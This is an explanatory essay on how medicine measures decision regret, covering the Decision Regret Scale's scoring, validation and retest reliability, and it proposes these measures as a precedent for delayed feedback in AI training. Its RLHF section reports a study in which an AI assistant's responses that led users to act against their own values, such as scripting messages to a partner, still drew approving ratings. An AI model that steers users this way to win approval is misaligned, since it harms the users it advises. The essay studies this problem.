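# Decision regret measurement in medicine as a precedent for AI feedback

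## Why medicine asks patients about regret, and why AI training might

Decision regret is distress or remorse about a past choice, usually with the thought that another option would have been better. Clinical researchers have measured it for more than two decades, mostly with short questionnaires that patients fill in weeks to years after choosing a treatment. Developers train AI assistants largely on ratings that people give immediately, before anyone knows how the advice turned out, and some researchers propose using judgments made later. Medical research on regret offers experience in collecting such judgments and evidence about how they go wrong.

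### One patient's choice

A 67-year-old man's biopsy has just shown prostate cancer that has not spread beyond the gland. His urologist offers him surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or monitoring, which means regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer advances. Much of the evidence comes from ProtecT, a British trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men to these options. The table below takes its 15-year results from *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of how doctors manage low-risk disease. The table's side-effect data, which cover six years, come from *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*.

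| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to distant sites | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Any clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Greater harm than under monitoring | – | Sexual function, continence | Sexual and bowel function |

The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. The differences in how often the cancer spread are larger. In the trial's report, *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) conclude that a man choosing a therapy has to weigh such benefits against the side effects.

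Suppose he has the surgery and is left incontinent. An observer has no good grounds for calling his choice a bad one. By the trial's figures, choosing surgery over monitoring prevents distant spread in roughly one man in 21 over 15 years, and nobody can find out whether he is that man. Even if somebody could, two men with identical tumours could disagree about how much incontinence is worth accepting to reduce the risk by about five percentage points, and both be right.

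The trial has its own limits. More than a third of its participants had cancers of intermediate or high risk, and monitoring relied mainly on a blood test, without the MRI scans that guide surveillance today. Over ten years, 54% of the men in the monitoring group changed treatment. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* points out that comparing the men by assigned group may therefore understate the harm that surgery and radiotherapy do. Better data would give our patient more accurate numbers, but he would still have to decide how much each outcome mattered to him.

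In a small study, urologists guessed their patients' priorities only slightly better than strangers did. Tentori, Pighin and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the gap*, asked 20 newly diagnosed Italian cancer patients to rate the importance of eight features of treatment, including curing the cancer, the length of treatment and permanent erectile dysfunction. Each patient's urologist, who had already discussed the options with him and recommended one, then guessed his ratings. So did an architect who had never met him and knew only his age and diagnosis. The researchers compared the guesses with the patients' answers by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The 10 urologists averaged 0.33 and the architects 0.29, both well below the 0.8 that earlier researchers had proposed as the minimum for letting a doctor judge on a patient's behalf.

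This was a pilot study, and its statistics only weakly support the claim that urologists do no better than architects. The gap between its results and 0.8 is much harder to dismiss. This evidence suggests that asking patients is the better way to learn what they value.

### How regret became something to measure

Health researchers call a choice like this one a preference-sensitive decision, because no option is clinically best and the right answer depends on what the patient values. The idea comes from the American researcher Jack Wennberg, who found that medical practice varied from place to place in ways that rates of disease could not explain. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* describes how Wennberg responded by dividing medical care into categories. Effective care is supported by such strong evidence that every suitable patient should receive it. Preference-sensitive care offers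 two or more valid approaches, and variation in this care is a problem when it reflects local professional habit instead of patients' wishes.

*Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* gives two reasons a decision can be preference-sensitive: either the evidence is too scarce to show which treatment works better, or the benefits and risks are well known but patients disagree about how much each matters. Decisions about early prostate cancer are now mostly of the second kind. When evidence was scarce, a patient looking back years later may have facts that were missing at the time. But if the odds were known all along, one patient's outcome is very little evidence of whether he weighed them well.

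If local habit had been deciding who got surgery, the remedy was to bring the patient's preferences into the consultation. In shared decision-making, the patient and clinician choose together, using the medical evidence and the patient's values. Researchers found this approach hard to evaluate because a hospital cannot count the patients who had the operation that suited them the way it counts those who survived.

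Part of the solution was the patient-reported outcome, in which patients describe their own health without a clinician interpreting their answers. This suits outcomes such as continence and sexual function, which patients know more about than any examiner. The practice spread beyond research. From April 2009, the National Health Service in England required hospitals to collect these reports for hip and knee replacements, hernia repairs and varicose vein surgery.

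But a report of symptoms doesn't show whether a patient regrets the choice. A man may be glad he had an operation that left him with poor bladder control, or wish he had waited even though he is in good health. Researchers therefore had to ask about the decision itself. *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2005) gathered some of the early surveys. In one, 16% of men treated for early prostate cancer felt at least somewhat regretful about their decision, whichever treatment they had chosen. Among men who had surgical or chemical castration for cancer that had already spread, 23% expressed regret. Among women who had both breasts removed as a precaution, 5% reported significant regrets. Researchers later asked similar questions in trials of decision aids, the leaflets, videos and web tools that set out a patient's options.

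### What decision regret is, and what it is not

The standard instrument is the Decision Regret Scale (DRS), a five-item questionnaire that Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. It measures "distress or remorse after a [healthcare] decision", a definition quoted on the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page. Scholars have offered both broader and narrower definitions of regret, but Connolly and Reb find that most agree that it is unpleasant, mixes thought with feeling, and compares what happened with something better that might have happened.

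A patient may regret the outcome (her cancer came back), the option (she picked the wrong treatment) or the process (she decided in a hurry, knowing too little). She can have one of these regrets without the others, like the patient in Connolly and Reb's example who is sorry that her cancer has returned but not that she declined further therapy. Someone can also regret a careless decision that happened to work out, although Connolly and Reb doubt that this is common, because people seldom go back over choices that ended well.

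Disappointment is closely related to regret. On the usual account, people feel regret when they compare the outcome with what another choice would have brought, and disappointment when they compare it with what better luck would have brought. A smoker with lung cancer may regret having smoked, and may also be disappointed when she thinks of friends who smoked as much and stayed well. Self-blame goes with regret, as *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* notes. However, Connolly and Reb knew of only one direct test of the distinction between regret and disappointment, which failed to confirm it.

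Ordinary people may not use the words in this way either. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008), in *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, gave Italian students an imaginary story about missing an important work meeting. In one version the student's own decision was to blame, and in the other, events beyond anyone's control were. Some students then rated their regret on a seven-point scale, and others rated their disappointment. Their ratings did not distinguish between the two versions. Even when the events were beyond anyone's control, regret averaged 5.14, compared with 4.54 for disappointment.

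Indirect statements distinguished far better between a decision and bad luck. When students rated how responsible they felt and how much they wished they had chosen differently, the average was 5.39 for the story about a decision and 2.90 for the story about bad luck. A fictional missed meeting is very different from cancer, and the Italian words may not draw quite the same distinctions as the English ones. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a patient agrees that she regrets her treatment, because she may mean that she chose badly or only that things went badly.

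Dissatisfaction is broader still, because people can feel it without thinking of an alternative or feeling responsible. In the same experiment, agreement with "I am satisfied about what happened to me" was related to how bad the students felt, but almost unrelated to whether they blamed themselves or events. Connolly and Reb describe a small study in which patients showed a similar separation between dissatisfaction and regret. In that study, 8 of 19 cancer patients thought the drawbacks of learning their genetic status outweighed the benefits, but only one regretted taking the test.

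A survey of women with silicone breast implants after cancer is harder to interpret. Asked whether they would choose silicone again, 34% said this was completely unlikely, but only 16% reported regrets about their reconstruction. Some of the women may have accepted their decision. The two questions were also about different things, the implant and the reconstruction, and the survey took place during a public controversy over silicone. A woman could refuse silicone now because of what she had since heard and still think her original choice was sensible.

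Anticipated regret is the regret that a person facing a choice expects to feel if things turn out badly. It can change behaviour. In one experiment, people who imagined how they would feel after unsafe sex reported less risky behaviour over the next five months than people who considered only how they felt about it. But people often predict their future emotions badly, so asking our prostate patient before surgery how much regret he expects to feel is a poor substitute for asking him later.

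### The same gap in AI training

AI developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not a good assistant. One of the main methods for the next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. In a common version, people compare or rate responses, and developers use these judgments to train a second model, the preference model, to predict what people will like. The assistant then produces many responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now also use synthetic data generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

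Most of this feedback is immediate ratings, given during an exchange or at its end. An immediate rating takes the user a second to give and the developer almost no effort to collect. A hindsight rating, given once the consequences are known, requires the developer to find the user again and ask. Medicine has the same imbalance. A clinic can easily hand out a satisfaction survey as patients leave, but the judgment that matters more to a patient may take a year to form.

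Sharma and colleagues offer some evidence that the gap matters. They examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that might lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. One example is a user who lets the assistant script every message to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

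The pattern reversed when the transcript showed that a user had already acted against their own values on the assistant's advice. Approval then fell well below average, which the researchers attributed to the regret that such transcripts often contain. Some users had sent a message the assistant drafted, then came back to say they regretted it instantly. Most people with such regrets probably never return to the chat to report them, so the developer records only their early approval.

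This evidence is only suggestive, because users chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. The bias in raw ratings also did not carry over directly into training. When the researchers tested a preference model on 360 prompts written to invite this kind of response, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such responses were.

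The parallel with medicine is closer for some uses of AI than for others. Software development made up about 40% of the ordinary Claude conversations that the team sampled separately, and it resembles Wennberg's effective care, because a program that crashes is wrong whatever its owner values. Advice about whether to leave a partner is much more like the prostate decision, and conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential harm, at about 8%. Medicine also has a practical advantage, because a clinic knows what the patient decided, when, and how to reach him, while an AI company may not know that a user made a decision.

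One word could cause confusion in moving between the fields. "Regret" in machine learning theory is a shortfall in performance against the best available policy, and nobody has to feel anything. It descends from the usage in decision theory, where regret is the difference in value between the decision made and the optimal one, as Wikipedia's *Regret (decision theory)* (2008) puts it. Over T rounds, a standard form is

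R = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the expected reward per round under the best policy and μ₁ to μ_T are the expected rewards of the actions actually taken. If the best policy would help 70 users in every 100 and the system in use helps 60, its regret after 1,000 conversations is 100 users, even if every one of them went away content. A patient who chose the best option and suffered a rare complication is the opposite case: she may feel bitter remorse with a shortfall of zero. The formula also presupposes an agreed measure of reward, which is exactly what a preference-sensitive decision lacks.

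Whether hindsight ratings would make good training labels therefore has to be decided on other grounds, and medicine has evidence on three relevant questions. The first is how reliable the ratings are, meaning how much a person's answer would change if somebody asked again two weeks later and nothing else had changed. The second is when to ask, because a judgment collected too early misses the consequences and one collected very late may come from somebody whose standards have changed. The third and hardest is what the answer means, since a patient who reports regret may be judging her decision, her luck, her doctor or her current health.

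## What the regret questionnaires ask and how they are scored

A patient who fills in the Decision Regret Scale (DRS) rates five short statements about a choice she has already made, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Paraphrased, the statements are that the decision was right, she regrets it, she would make the same choice again, it did her a lot of harm, and it was wise.

The respondent first reads a short instruction to think back to one particular decision. According to the PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a protocol for researchers who want to use the scale, it suits discrete decisions, such as whether to have a genetic test, but is poorly suited to ongoing processes, such as a diagnostic work-up or a treatment plan. Choosing prostate surgery is clearly a discrete decision. Monitoring is harder to classify because a man who chooses it can change his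 mind after any blood test, so it isn't obvious which decision he would be rating. OHRI, which offers the scale free of charge, lets researchers add the name of the condition or decision but forbids any other change.

### From five answers to one score

The statements about regret and harm run the opposite way from the other three. The researcher therefore reverses those two answers, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2, before averaging all five:

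DRS = 25 × (average of the five answers − 1)

A score of 0 means no regret, and 100 is the most regret the scale can record. Changing the answer to one statement by one step changes the score by five points. The table shows the answers of three imaginary patients and how many points out of 100 each answer is worth after any reversal.

| Statement, in substance | Mildly content | Mildly content, one neutral answer | Harmed, but sure of the choice |
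|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was right | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| I regret the choice (reversed) | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| I would choose the same again | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm (reversed) | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| The decision was wise | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **Score (average)** | **25** | **30** | **20** |

A mildly content patient with no complaint agrees with the three favourable statements and disagrees with the two unfavourable ones, but not strongly. If she instead neither agrees nor disagrees that she regrets her choice, her score rises to 30.

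Those five points can change how researchers describe her regret. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, followed several earlier studies in calling a score of 0 no regret, 5 to 25 mild regret, and 30 or more moderate to strong regret. They defended the boundary at 30 with the same arithmetic: a patient who mildly endorses the choice on four statements and is neutral or worse on the fifth scores at least 30. They also acknowledged that researchers have not agreed on any cut-off.

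The harmed patient might be a man left incontinent by surgery who is still certain he was right to have it. He strongly agrees that the choice did him a lot of harm, yet his score of 20 is lower than that of the mildly content patient, who reports no harm. Anyone who sees only the totals would think the harmed man had the better experience.

Most scores are near the bottom of the scale. Becerra-Perez and colleagues analysed the answers of 258 Canadian patients, who were telephoned two weeks after seeing a family doctor. The mean score was 11.7 and the median was 5, one step above zero. By the labels above, about 43% of the patients had no regret, 45% had mild regret and 12% had moderate to strong regret. In a group like this, much of the difference between patients' scores comes from whether they choose "agree" or "strongly agree".

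The scale's developers worded two statements negatively to counter acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, as Haun, Schakowski and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*. This works only partly, because someone who ticks "agree" for every statement scores 45, which is well into the moderate-to-strong range.

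Reversal can also lead to scoring errors. The scoring instructions in the PhenX Toolkit omit both the reversal and the averaging. A researcher who followed them literally would give 200 points to a patient with no regret and 300 to a patient with the most regret possible, although the maximum score is supposed to be 100. Only a patient who strongly agreed with every statement, including those about regret and harm, would score 0.

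### The 2003 validation

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues developed the Decision Regret Scale (DRS) because they could find no validated and reliable tool for measuring regret after health care decisions (*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, 2003). They gave it to four groups of patients who were making different decisions.

They first examined internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to different items rise and fall together. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 as consistency increases, and researchers commonly regard 0.8 or more as good. Alpha ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across the four groups. Becerra-Perez and colleagues later found a lower value, 0.74, in their family-practice patients.

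These figures are less impressive than they look, because the items overlap. The statements that a decision was right, that it was wise and that one would make it again mean nearly the same thing, so few patients would accept one and reject another. A high alpha shows that patients answer the items consistently, but the items could be measuring something other than regret.

The researchers compared scores on the scale with scores on other questionnaires to find out what the scale was measuring. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of variation that two measures have in common.

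| Compared with | Correlation with DRS | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | −0.40 to −0.60 | 16% to 36% |
| Decisional conflict | 0.31 to 0.52 | 10% to 27% |
| Overall quality of life | −0.25 to −0.27 | 6% to 7% |

Regret scores were most closely related to patients' opinions of the decision and least to how well their lives were going. The scores also differed between groups that felt differently about their decisions. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for, but it only compares patients' answers on one form with their answers on another, and there is no independent test of whether a patient really regrets a choice. The validation also did not include retesting, so it did not show how much the same patient's score would vary from week to week.

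The correlation with decisional conflict depends partly on wording. Decisional conflict is a person's uncertainty about which option to take, and researchers measure it near the time of the choice with the Decisional Conflict Scale. In the version in the scale's *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993), the patient first marks the option she prefers, which isn't scored. She then rates 16 statements from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and the researcher multiplies her average rating by 25 to get a score from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). Patients who score below 25 tend to act on their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure.

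The statements form five groups, each with its own subscore:

- **Informed:** she knows the options, their benefits and their risks.
- **Values:** she is clear about which benefits and risks matter most to her.
- **Support:** she has enough advice and support, and nobody is pressuring her.
- **Uncertainty:** she feels sure, and finds the decision easy.
- **Effective decision:** her choice is informed and reflects what is important to her, she expects to stick with it, and she is satisfied with it.

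The last group overlaps with the DRS. A patient who is satisfied with her decision and expects to stick with it will probably also think it was right, so the two scales would correlate somewhat even if uncertainty and regret were unrelated.

The conflict scale's main advantage is its subscores. If patients at a clinic score badly on the informed group, the staff know they need to explain the options better. A high DRS score doesn't show them what to improve, because all five statements concern the decision as a whole or its results. However, the conflict scale can miss a patient who feels well informed and quite certain on the day but later learns that she had misunderstood a risk.

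### Which kind of regret the items measure

In *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret*, van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues (2015) wrote or borrowed 18 statements to measure regret about the option, the outcome and the process separately. They tested the statements in a decision aid trial that started with 240 Dutch men with localised prostate cancer. The trial excluded men who wanted surveillance, so all the participants were choosing between surgery and forms of radiotherapy.

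Seven of the statements were about process, such as whether the man had made a well-informed choice and whether he wanted clearer advice. The men rated these statements two weeks after deciding, before treatment began. Six and twelve months after treatment, they rated seven statements about the option and four about the outcome. These eleven included all five DRS statements.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Four DRS statements fell into the option group: that the decision was right, that it was wise, that the man regretted the choice and that he would make it again. The DRS statement about harm fell into the outcome group, with the statements about regret over side effects and over how the treatment had turned out. The groups were the same at both times.

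This evidence suggests that four of the DRS's five statements measure option regret and one measures outcome regret. None is plainly about process. The closest is the statement that the decision was wise, which a patient might read as a comment on how carefully he made it. The Dutch men's answers suggest that they didn't read it that way, but the analysis left out the process statements, so it could not show whether answers to "wise" would have grouped with answers to those instead.

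On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), the men's average ratings a year after treatment were 2.9 for regretting the side effects, 2.0 for the choice having done a lot of harm, and 1.5 for regretting the choice. Many of the men evidently regretted the side effects but not their choice. Poor urinary function was much more closely related to outcome regret (a correlation of −0.46) than to option regret (−0.18). The harm statement therefore makes the DRS score partly reflect the patient's current health, and it can add up to 20 points by itself.

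Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues had good reason to ask about the decision process so early. In earlier research, patients whose treatment went well remembered the decision as easier, and other researchers had suggested that patients with problems afterwards may shift responsibility for the choice to someone else. If a man is asked a year later how he decided, his answer may partly reflect how he is doing by then.

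Asking men before treatment kept the outcome from influencing their answers, but the process score measured something closer to feeling badly informed than to regret. The men could not yet look back on the consequences of treatment, and only one of the seven process statements mentions regret. The score also had a correlation of −0.97 with an existing measure of informed choice, so the two measured almost the same thing.

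### Other ways of asking

Clark and colleagues developed a regret scale specifically for prostate cancer. *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret* used a two-question form of it. Men rated whether they would have been better off with a different treatment, from definitely false to definitely true, and how much of the time they wished they could change their mind, from none to all of it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the researchers classified men who scored 40 or more as having regret. *The Association Between Financial Toxicity and Treatment Regret* used Clark's scale three and five years after enrolment and described scores of 40 or more as clinically significant.

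The first of these questions explicitly compares the chosen treatment with another, a comparison the DRS leaves mostly implicit. The second measures how often a man dwells on his choice, which the DRS doesn't measure at all. Two men who think they chose wrongly could give identical answers on the DRS even if one seldom thinks about it and the other goes over it every night.

With only two questions, though, each answer has a large effect on the score. If both carry equal weight and the answers are evenly spaced, no score is possible between 37.5 and 50, and a man who gives the neutral answer twice scores 50 and counts as regretful. Answers to the question about being better off can also reflect hindsight. A man who had a rare complication could truthfully say another treatment would have been better for him and still believe he made the best choice with what he knew.

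The six-item Satisfaction with Decision scale measures satisfaction instead of regret. According to Haun and colleagues, it is meant to measure satisfaction with a health care decision independently of whether the outcome was good or bad. Its internal consistency was 0.88 in the original validation. Patients can answer it before treatment starts, which makes it practical for a clinic. Haun and colleagues dropped the item about how well the patient expects to carry out the decision because their participants' decisions were in the past.

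This scale doesn't capture the comparison with an alternative, since people can be dissatisfied without making one. In the 2003 validation, it shared at most 36% of its variation with the DRS, which is too little for researchers to use low satisfaction as a substitute for regret.

Some researchers rely on a single question. *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis*, a Korean study, used the full DRS but based its main result on one statement, "I regret the choice that was made", which the team considered the most direct. It counted patients as regretful only if they agreed or strongly agreed with that statement. The patient in the first table with one neutral answer has no regret by that rule, but moderate to strong regret by the labels that Becerra-Perez and colleagues used.

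A single question makes it easier to survey people whom a longer form might put off. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, German researchers used one DRS item to survey 3,408 men who had undergone prostate surgery. The men were almost 79 on average, their surgery had been an average of 16.5 years earlier, and 10.9% reported regret. A percentage of people who regret their surgery is also easier to understand than an average score of 11.7 out of 100. But if a man misreads the statement or ticks the wrong end of the scale, he is put in the wrong category, and there are no other answers to reveal the mistake.

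*The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) uses ten statements to measure the two parts of regret, feeling and thought, separately. Five statements are about feelings, including guilt, self-blame and wanting to kick oneself. The other five are about thoughts and are variations on "I should have decided differently".

The researchers asked 180 American psychology students to describe something they regretted and then rate the statements. A statistical model with two components fitted the answers much better than a model with one, which is good evidence that regret has two parts, though the two were closely correlated (0.67). Students with higher feeling scores also reported slightly more general distress (0.17), while the link between thought scores and distress was too weak to distinguish from chance (0.07). The difference between those two correlations narrowly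 missed statistical significance, so the evidence that the two parts have different consequences is rather thin.

The Decision Regret Scale's (DRS) developers defined regret as distress or remorse, but only one of their five statements names an emotion. A man who concludes that radiotherapy would have suited him better could get a high score without being distressed. Another who feels guilty about how his operation has affected his wife, but still thinks it was the right choice, could score close to zero.

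The two scales also differ in how they treat responsibility. The DRS refers to "the choice that was made", without specifying who made it, so a patient who left everything to her surgeon can still answer. Several statements in the Regret Elements Scale are worded as if the patient had made the decision herself. In a second study, both halves of the Regret Elements Scale correlated with feeling responsible for what happened (0.45 and 0.49) but not with holding other people responsible, which helps to separate regret from anger at a doctor.

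The scale has practical weaknesses as a medical instrument. It is twice as long as the DRS, and all ten statements lean towards regret, so it cannot correct for people who habitually agree. The students were also recalling something they already regretted, whereas many patients regret nothing.

Asking patients about regret may also cause them to feel it. In *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022) report that regret was difficult to assess in a study of shared decision-making about breast cancer surgery, and that the questions caused one patient to feel regret. One case cannot show how often this happens, but ten statements that all suggest a mistake may plausibly cause regret more often than a form that begins by proposing that the decision was right.

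### When a relative answers

Parents decide for young children, and families often decide for adults who are too ill to decide for themselves. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* (Maillard, Beckmann and colleagues, 2023) found 23 studies of relatives' regret about surgery, 18 of them about operations on children. Researchers used the original DRS in 13 of these studies, a choice they could justify only by its validation in patients.

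Reported regret varied widely with the method. When researchers put an open question to 623 parents of circumcised boys, only three (0.5%) expressed regret. Five studies of parents whose sons had surgery for hypospadias, a condition in which the opening of the penis is in the wrong place, used the DRS, counted any score above zero as regret, and found it in 45% to 92% of parents. Hypospadias repair is a more complicated operation than circumcision. But a parent scores above zero on the DRS merely by agreeing, instead of strongly agreeing, that the decision was right, while a parent who answers an open question has to bring up regret unprompted.

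Two teams in the review adapted the scale. One studied relatives of people who had brain surgery and removed the statement about harm. A relative could read "did me a lot of harm" as referring to their own suffering or, loosely, to the patient's. Removing the statement avoids this ambiguity but leaves the scale with no statement about the outcome.

The other team surveyed relatives of women who had breast cancer surgery and replaced nearly all of the DRS statements. Relatives said whether they wished the patient had chosen a different operation or surgeon, taken more time, or consulted more doctors. These statements cover the process of deciding, which the DRS neglects. But they are about someone else's conduct, so a husband who wishes his wife had seen another surgeon may not regret anything he did himself.

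Haun and colleagues made a lighter adaptation for bereaved relatives and friends of cancer patients, and the DRS's original developer checked it. They made the statements plural ("The decisions were right") so that people could judge a whole course of treatment. They recruited 361 participants through German grief-support websites and online groups, and found an internal consistency of 0.83. Their analysis also supported treating the five statements as measuring one thing. This doesn't contradict the Dutch finding about the harm statement, because that was the only one of the five about outcomes and so had no others to group with.

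The plural wording suits the last months of a serious illness, when one treatment decision follows another. But a widow who thinks the chemotherapy was right and the final operation wrong has to combine the two judgments in her answers, and the researcher can't tell which decision she regrets. The median score in this group was 40, compared with 5 among the Canadian family-practice patients. Grief, the deaths themselves and recruitment through support groups could all have contributed to the gap, so it doesn't measure how much worse these families' decisions were.

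*Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* studied people deciding for patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness. The researchers knew of the caregiver version by Haun and colleagues but used the original patients' DRS because it has been tested more widely. This makes their results easier to compare with those of other studies, but the statements were written for the person who had the treatment. The researchers also counted any score above 25 as high regret. By that standard, a daughter who mildly endorses the choice she made for her father on every statement but one, and answers that one neutrally, has high regret.

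## How much error a regret score contains

Suppose a patient scores 25 on the Decision Regret Scale (DRS) this week and 40 next week. Her regret may have grown, or she may feel the same but have ticked "neither agree nor disagree" for three statements that she had mildly answered in her choice's favour the first time. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how much scores vary when regret hasn't changed.

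### Consistency within one sitting and between two

Test-retest reliability is how closely the same people's scores agree when they answer twice within a short time. Researchers report internal consistency far more often because it requires only one set of answers. For a questionnaire with k statements, they calculate Cronbach's alpha as

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the separate answers / variance of their total)

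Variance measures how widely people's answers spread. If patients who answer one statement unfavourably tend to answer the others unfavourably too, patients' totals spread much more widely than the separate answers do, and alpha approaches 1.

This formula uses answers from only one occasion. If patients' answers depended entirely on their mood, each might give five regretful answers on a bad day and five contented ones on a good day. Alpha would be excellent on either day, but the scores would be useless as a record of anyone's lasting opinion. Conversely, adults asked for their shoe size, birth month and number of siblings would give the same answers every week, but alpha would be close to zero.

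Brehaut and colleagues did not retest anyone when they validated the DRS. By contrast, *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995) evaluated an older questionnaire with 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. A retest of some of them two weeks later gave a reliability of 0.81.

Later researchers have sometimes overlooked this gap. In *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022) describe the DRS as stable over time, although their own 2,534 Italian students each answered it only once.

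### A one-week retest in China

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, analysed the answers of 704 inpatients at eight hospitals in Guangdong province. Alpha was 0.74. In their published figures, the variances of the five answers add up to 4.35 and the variance of the total is 10.56, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 4.35/10.56).

At least 30 of the patients answered again a week later, on the same ward and in the same kind of face-to-face interview. The researchers waited one week instead of two partly because more than half of the patients reported poor health, which might have worsened by then. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71. This can be read as 71% of the variation in scores coming from lasting differences between people, and the other 29% from people answering differently on different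 occasions.

That share can be turned into points on the scale. The scores had a standard deviation of 16.25, so their variance was 264. Twenty-nine per cent of 264 is 77, and the square root of 77 is about 8.8. In general,

standard error of one score = standard deviation × √(1 − retest correlation)

If a patient could answer the questionnaire many times without remembering her earlier answers or changing her mind, about two-thirds of her scores would fall within 8.8 points of her average, and 95% would fall within about 17 points. So a patient who scores 25 could plausibly have an average anywhere from 8 to 42.

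A change is harder to measure than a single score because both scores contain error. The smallest change that would be unlikely to arise from error alone, at the usual 95% level, is

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 8.8 ≈ 24 points

Scores move in steps of five points, so in practice a patient's score has to change by 25 points. That would happen if she moved each of her five answers one step in the same direction, for instance from strongly to mildly endorsing her choice.

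The correlation of 0.71 is uncertain because so few patients took the retest. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85, and the table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval. The last column estimates how many patients would cross the popular cut-off of 25 if they answered again. It assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped curve and that 39.8% of patients score above the cut-off, as in this sample.

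| Retest correlation | Standard error of one score | Smallest detectable change | Patients who would cross the cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (low end) | 11.7 | 32 | About 1 in 3 |
| 0.71 (estimate) | 8.8 | 24 | About 1 in 4 |
| 0.85 (high end) | 6.3 | 17 | About 1 in 6 |

Even the high end is discouraging for anyone who wants to label individual patients as regretful.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some patients probably remembered their first answers, which would make the scale look more stable than it is. Others may have changed their minds, since they were still in hospital and learning how their treatment was going. The calculation counts any such change as error.

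A retest also misses errors that people repeat. A patient who hides her regret from the interviewer both times will look reliable. Becerra-Perez and colleagues worried that patients in their Canadian telephone interviews may have played down their regret to protect their relationship with their doctor. Xu and colleagues report that some medical professionals forbade the survey in their study because they feared it would damage relations between doctors and patients.

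Random error matters much less in groups because it averages out. The standard error is 8.8 points for one patient's score but about 0.9 for the mean score of 100 patients. The DRS can therefore be too imprecise to judge one patient but adequate for comparing two large groups. Averaging two scores from the same patient also helps modestly, reducing the standard error from 8.8 to 6.2 points if the errors on the two occasions are independent.

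### Retests in Germany, Turkey and Japan

Haun and colleagues retested 60 of the bereaved German relatives and friends in their study after a median of 12 weeks. The retest correlation was again 0.71, although the paper's abstract gives 0.73. They reported a standard error of 10.74 points and a smallest detectable change of 29.76.

Both figures are probably too low. The standard deviation in the full German sample was about 26 points. With a retest correlation of 0.71, the formula gives a standard error of 14.0 and a smallest detectable change of 39. The published standard error of 10.74 is what the formula gives with alpha (0.83) in place of the retest correlation.

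The participants' changes fit the larger figure better. The average change was less than one point, but the range expected to contain 95% of individual changes ran from −40 to +42. Ten of the 60 people changed by more than 29.76 points. If that were the true limit of the error, only about three would be expected to do so by chance. Some of this variation may not be error, though, because people could have changed their minds over the twelve weeks.

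A Turkish retest gave a much better result. Telata, Ozel and colleagues (2021), in *Turkish version methodological validation study of the Decision Regret Scale*, telephoned 53 women who had had a hysterectomy for benign growths in the womb, then called them again at least 15 days later. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.945. With a standard deviation of 17.71, that implies a standard error of about 4 points and a smallest detectable change of about 12.

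These women were likely to give stable answers because their surgery was at least six months in the past and they were free of the disease that had led to it. Telata and colleagues also used a less strict statistic, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which would be a perfect 1 even if every woman scored ten points higher the second time. The average score was 13 and the standard deviation was nearly 18, so most of the women must have had low scores while a few had much higher ones. In such a group, a few people who report high regret both times can produce a high correlation, even if everyone else's near-zero scores change between the two tests.

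In *Validation of a Japanese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, Tanno (2016) gave the questionnaire to 80 surgical patients twice, three weeks apart. Telata and colleagues cite a Japanese retest correlation of 0.85, but Tanno's abstract gives that figure as alpha, which measures internal consistency, so Telata and colleagues may have confused the two.

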